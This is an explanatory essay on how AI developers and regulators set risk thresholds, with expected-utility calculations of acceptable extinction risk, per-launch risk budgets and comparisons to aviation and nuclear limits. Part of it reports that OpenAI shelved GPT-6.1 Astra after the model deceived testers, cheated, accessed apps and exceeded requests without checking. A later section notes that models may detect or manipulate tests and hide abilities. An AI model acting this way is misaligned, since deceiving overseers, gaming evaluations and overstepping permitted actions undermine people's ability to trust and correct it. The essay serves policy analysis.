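Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's policy sets no limit on risk that applies regardless of the benefits, so the judgment depends on the utility function of whoever makes it. Given the same evidence, someone with logarithmic utility could approve a 30% risk of extinction that someone with γ = 2 would reject.

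A company's risk threshold can also depend on what its rivals do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped this unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. For models that can automate AI research, it now promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case for safety, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

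Such comparisons can mislead. In an earlier example, a careful developer's launch with a 20% risk of extinction was better than a rival's launch with a 30% risk. That comparison applies only if the careful developer's launch prevents the rival's. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the total risk is 44%.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It aims to prevent "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" this risk before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Benefits aren't among the factors that OpenAI's safety advisers use to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, though company leaders make the final decision.

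If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards on three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. The third condition gives little protection by itself, since a 4% risk would satisfy it if the rival's risk were 5%.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses capability thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews whether its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't define "acceptable" as a probability. When Google DeepMind introduced the framework in 2024, it wrote about balancing risk reduction against access and innovation. In the February 2025 version, it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend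 on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to imposing a duty about risk itself. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance what risk they will accept, add a safety margin, and proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable by their own criteria. The criteria must refer to capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

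| Framework | Basis of the threshold | Can benefits offset risk? | Can rivals' conduct loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capabilities and how people use the model | Yes, with no stated limit | Yes, the promises to delay depend on rivals |
| OpenAI | Capabilities | Not a listed factor | Yes, on three conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities | The company seeks a balance | Possibly, if others don't adopt similar measures |
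| EU code | Capabilities, with optional risk estimates | No explicit rule | No explicit exception |

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Two decisions by OpenAI in September 2026 show how such thresholds work in practice. The first concerned GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Soon afterwards, it described a two-week pause in some training and put its largest planned training run on hold, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains.

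OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

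The second decision, which OpenAI confirmed on September 28, was not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the model's high level of deception as a reason. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better at completing tasks without human help.

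OpenAI released a model that had crossed the company's highest capability threshold and shelved another, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of how it behaved in tests. A company can usually still launch a model that crosses a capability threshold if it builds the safeguards that threshold requires and trusts them to work. The reported reasons for shelving Astra don't include an estimate of how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

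The earlier models suggest how small a risk of extinction would have justified the decision. Suppose the AI model would have raised everyone's consumption by 1% for three months, until a safer replacement arrived. That gain is worth 0.0025 years of consumption per person. In an extinction, a person with 40 years left would lose the equivalent of about 240 years of consumption, since each year of life is worth six years of consumption. The highest acceptable risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000. With a gain this small, this limit is nearly the same for every utility function in Jones's models.

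Even if shelving one model delays everything that later models would bring, as a company might object, the earlier reasoning about waiting implies that a three-month delay adds only about 0.2% to existing people's chance of dying before the reward arrives, however large the reward is. For someone who doesn't discount the future, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

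### Dividing a risk budget among launches

The cutoffs from Jones's models apply to the whole gamble on AI, while companies approve one model at a time. If the total cutoff is p* and there will be n launches with equal and independent risks, each may carry a risk of at most

1 − (1 − p*)^(1/n)

With γ = 3 and 10% growth, Jones's cutoff for total risk is 1.9%, or about 0.1% per launch over 20 launches. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 26.5%, or about 1.5% per launch. The table gives these per-launch limits and the total risk if five companies each use the whole cutoff.

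| Reward from AI | γ | Total cutoff | Allowance for each of 20 launches | Total risk from five such companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1.01 | 35.0% | 2.1% | 88% |
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 0.25% | 22% |
| 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% | 0.10% | 9% |
| 10% growth, deaths halved | 2 | 29.0% | 1.7% | 82% |
| 10% growth, deaths halved | 3 | 26.5% | 1.5% | 79% |

Häggström's warning about repeated releases implies that a company shouldn't compare each launch's risk with the cutoff for total risk. Twenty launches with a 1.9% risk of extinction each add up to a total risk of 32%, and 20 launches at 26.5% each make extinction almost certain.

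The last column shows that one company can't keep the total risk within the limit just by accounting carefully for its own launches. If five companies make 20 launches each, the allowance per launch must fall to about 0.02% in the strictest case and 0.3% if deaths are halved. No company can enforce this alone, and each has a reason to claim a larger share. A threshold that permits anything that adds little to the existing risk has the same weakness, because many small additions can make a large total.

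The risks of different launches may not be independent. For example, launches that rely on the same safety method may all be safe or all be dangerous. But the total risk cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks, so dividing 1.9% by 20 keeps the total within the budget however the risks are related.

Equal shares also ignore how much each launch would bring. A launch that only makes a chatbot more pleasant shouldn't be allowed as much risk as one that cures cancer. An expected utility maximizer would weigh each launch's risk against its benefit. If each successful launch permanently doubles consumption, and consumption otherwise stays the same, the highest acceptable risk for each launch is as follows.

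| Launch | γ = 1, no ceiling | γ = 2, ceiling of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Second | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Third | 8.6% | 1.8% |
| Fourth | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| Tenth | 5.4% | 0.01% |
| All ten together | 54% | 14.3% |

Whether utility has a ceiling makes little difference to the acceptable risk at first. But with each success, the acceptable risk roughly halves when γ = 2, where utility is bounded, while it falls slowly under logarithmic utility. A company that thinks the ceiling is low should therefore lower its risk threshold as society gets richer, even if its models aren't becoming more dangerous.

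These separate decisions also add up correctly. At the cutoff, the chance of surviving a launch is the utility before it divided by the utility after it. When we multiply the chances for a whole series, the intermediate utilities cancel:

U₀/U₁ × U₁/U₂ × … × Uₙ₋₁/Uₙ = U₀/Uₙ

The total risk is thus 1 − U₀/Uₙ, the same as the cutoff for a single launch that brings all the gains at once. With γ = 2, it never exceeds 14.3%, however many launches there are. The total can exceed this cutoff only if a company credits each launch with more than that launch adds, for instance by counting the abundance it expects from the tenth model as a benefit of the first nine as well.

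### Limits that ignore benefits

Regulators of other dangerous technologies usually set risk limits that don't rise with a particular project's benefits. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, any failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Aviation regulators derived this figure from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of these accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems, then divided the resulting allowance of one accident per 10 million flight hours among an assumed 100 kinds of failure.

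Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear power plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, or roughly one death per two million people a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors only just met this benchmark, one such accident would happen every 25 years on average.

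The computer scientist Stuart Russell (not the philosopher Russell cited earlier) has suggested that the risk of human extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. He reasons that societies already demand very low odds of a nuclear meltdown, and extinction would be far worse. He also doubts that anyone knows how to control AI systems that could cause extinction. Jones quotes the question "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?"

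The physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a highly advanced AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly would have stopped the first atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Tegmark has estimated that the constant is above 90% for a race to build such AI. That estimate rests partly on experiments in which weaker AI systems tried to supervise stronger ones, and on a simplified model of how supervision would work with much stronger systems.

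The Compton constant is an estimate of the danger, so a developer who calculated it would still have to decide what value was acceptable. One possible limit is Compton's three in a million, which is hundreds of times stricter than the 0.1% per launch in the budget above.

Expected utility theory can support a limit as low as Stuart Russell's only if AI's benefits are very small. With Jones's value of life, a one in 100 million risk to a person with 40 years left is equivalent to losing about ten cents of consumption. If people would pay more than ten cents a year for AI's benefits, a planner who counted only existing people would accept a higher risk. Counting future generations makes the limit more reasonable, because if humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years at its present size, the same risk costs about $240 per living person a year.

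A ceiling on utility could also produce this limit, but only if it were absurdly low. If the present has a utility of 6 and extinction has a utility of 0, the best possible future could have a utility of at most 6.00000006. People don't behave as if life were this close to perfect. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, which implies that people accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for about $1,000. Someone with such a low ceiling would refuse that risk for any sum. A fixed limit and a ceiling on utility both prevent rewards from justifying every risk, but a limit this strict needs a different justification.

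One possible ground for limiting risk is that people have a right not to face a serious risk for someone else's benefit. This fits nuclear regulation, which protects a plant's neighbors even though people far away use most of the electricity. It also fits AI, because almost none of the people at risk have consented to it. But a right against every risk would forbid planes from flying over houses. A limit based on rights therefore still needs a number, which regulators have usually based on the risks that people already live with. The nuclear standard would limit each person's risk of dying because of AI to about one in two million a year, 50 times Stuart Russell's figure.

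Distrust of developers is a stronger reason to set a risk limit that doesn't depend on the benefits. A company that stands to earn billions from a launch may underestimate the risk and exaggerate the reward. If its risk estimates are typically ten times too low, keeping the true risk below 1.5% requires limiting the estimated risk to 0.15%.

Competition makes these errors worse. Suppose five companies are considering similar launches that are all too dangerous, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. This argument doesn't depend on whether utility is bounded. Even someone who would accept a large risk for a large reward could want a strict public rule because they don't trust the people who would apply a looser one.

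The main drawback of a fixed limit is that not launching can also be dangerous. If a launch has a 0.1% risk of causing extinction but would remove a 1% risk of extinction from pandemics or war, a limit that ignores benefits would forbid it and leave humanity less safe. Regulators could avoid this by limiting the total risk of extinction instead of AI's contribution to it. But a company could then justify almost any launch by claiming that the world was already in great danger, which brings back the problem of trust.

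### Paying to lower the risk

A company or government can also spend money to make a launch safer. In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should spend to reduce its existential risk. A comparison with Covid-19 motivated the paper. The United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

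In the model, the risk comes once, at the end of a period that lasts about a decade. If society spends an amount x per person, the risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, N is the number of people and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones starts with a 1% risk, half of it removable, and assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

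The value of life explains why this price is so large for a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

Nobody knows the true parameters, so Jones varied them across 10 million simulations. The table shows how the results change if the planner also values future people, or if the risk could be larger.

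| Assumptions | Average best spending, share of GDP | Simulations with at least 1% | Simulations with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, no weight on future people | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Risk of 0–2%, some weight on future people | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk of 0–10%, no weight on future people | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the second row, the planner cares about a future population only as large as today's. In all three rows, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is best in most simulations.

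The 65.1% is the share of simulations that gave this result when Jones drew the parameters from wide ranges chosen by assumption, not the probability that this much spending is right. The least certain parameter is how much spending reduces risk. If spending were five times less effective than in Jones's starting case, the best amount would be zero. It would also be zero if the initial risk were only 0.1% and everything else stayed the same.

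The case for spending to reduce the risk still depends less on the utility function than the case for launching does. Jones bases the case for spending on the lives people already have and ignores the gains AI might bring. Counting an unlimited reward would only strengthen it. People who disagree about whether a launch is worth a 10% risk can therefore agree to pay to reduce that risk.

Spending can't replace a threshold, however. In Jones's starting case, no amount of spending can bring the risk below 0.5%, so a planner who allows at most a 0.1% risk from the launch would have to wait for better safety methods.

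Companies already bear some of these costs. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That figure is a share of one part of a company's budget, not of GDP, and it doesn't measure how much the monitoring lowers the risk.

### Telling a 0.1% risk from a 5% one

One objection to any numerical threshold is that present tests can't distinguish a 0.1% risk of extinction from a 5% one. Over twenty independent launches, the total risk would be about 2% in the first case and 64% in the second.

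Engineers can measure a failure rate by repeating a test. If a system passes 59 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. To show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, they need about 3,000 trials. Nobody can run trials of human extinction, so AI developers have to count milder failures, such as attempts to deceive a tester, and then guess how often these would lead to disaster.

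Models may also behave differently during tests. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and OpenAI plans for the possibility that models will hide their abilities. A model that recognized every test could pass 3,000 of them and still be dangerous.

Experience wouldn't settle the question quickly either. Humanity would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 launches if each had a 5% risk, and a 98% chance if each had a 0.1% risk. Survival would therefore be less than three times as likely under the lower risk, so it would be only weak evidence that the lower estimate is correct.

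Capability thresholds avoid the problem as long as models are weak. A developer doesn't need to know how likely a model is to try to build a biological weapon if it can't help anyone build one. This is a good reason to use capabilities as triggers for further action, but once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to argue that it is safe based on its behavior and the strength of the safeguards, which are much harder to measure. Even capabilities can be hard to define. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times and admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

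A safety margin makes up for some of this uncertainty. OpenAI began to act on GPT-6 Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical capability, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. A developer can do the same with probabilities by averaging the plausible risks instead of using the most likely one. Suppose a company is 90% confident that a launch has a 0.1% risk of causing extinction but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%. The average is 0.59%, which is about six times the allowance for γ = 3 with growth alone, but well within the 1.5% allowance if AI also halves deaths. So even a very rough estimate can be enough to make the decision under some assumptions about utility.

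The weakness of this method is that the company must choose the 90% and 10% weights itself. Someone who thinks the two figures are equally likely gets an average of 2.55%, which exceeds both allowances.

Outside reviewers can challenge such judgments. If a Risk Report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public version, Anthropic commits to showing the missing parts to at least one external reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their disagreements. They can't stop a launch, though; the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead.

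OpenAI wants developers to document their reasoning before they continue any major training run that rewards models for succeeding at tasks. It published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. Other hazardous industries already use them. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that earlier models didn't have.

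A regulator couldn't determine from a written argument of this kind whether the risk was 0.1% or 5%, but could see which assumptions kept the estimate low. The regulator could then refuse permission if a plausible change in one of those assumptions raised the estimate above the limit. For that to work, someone other than the developer would have to set the limit and have the power to enforce it.
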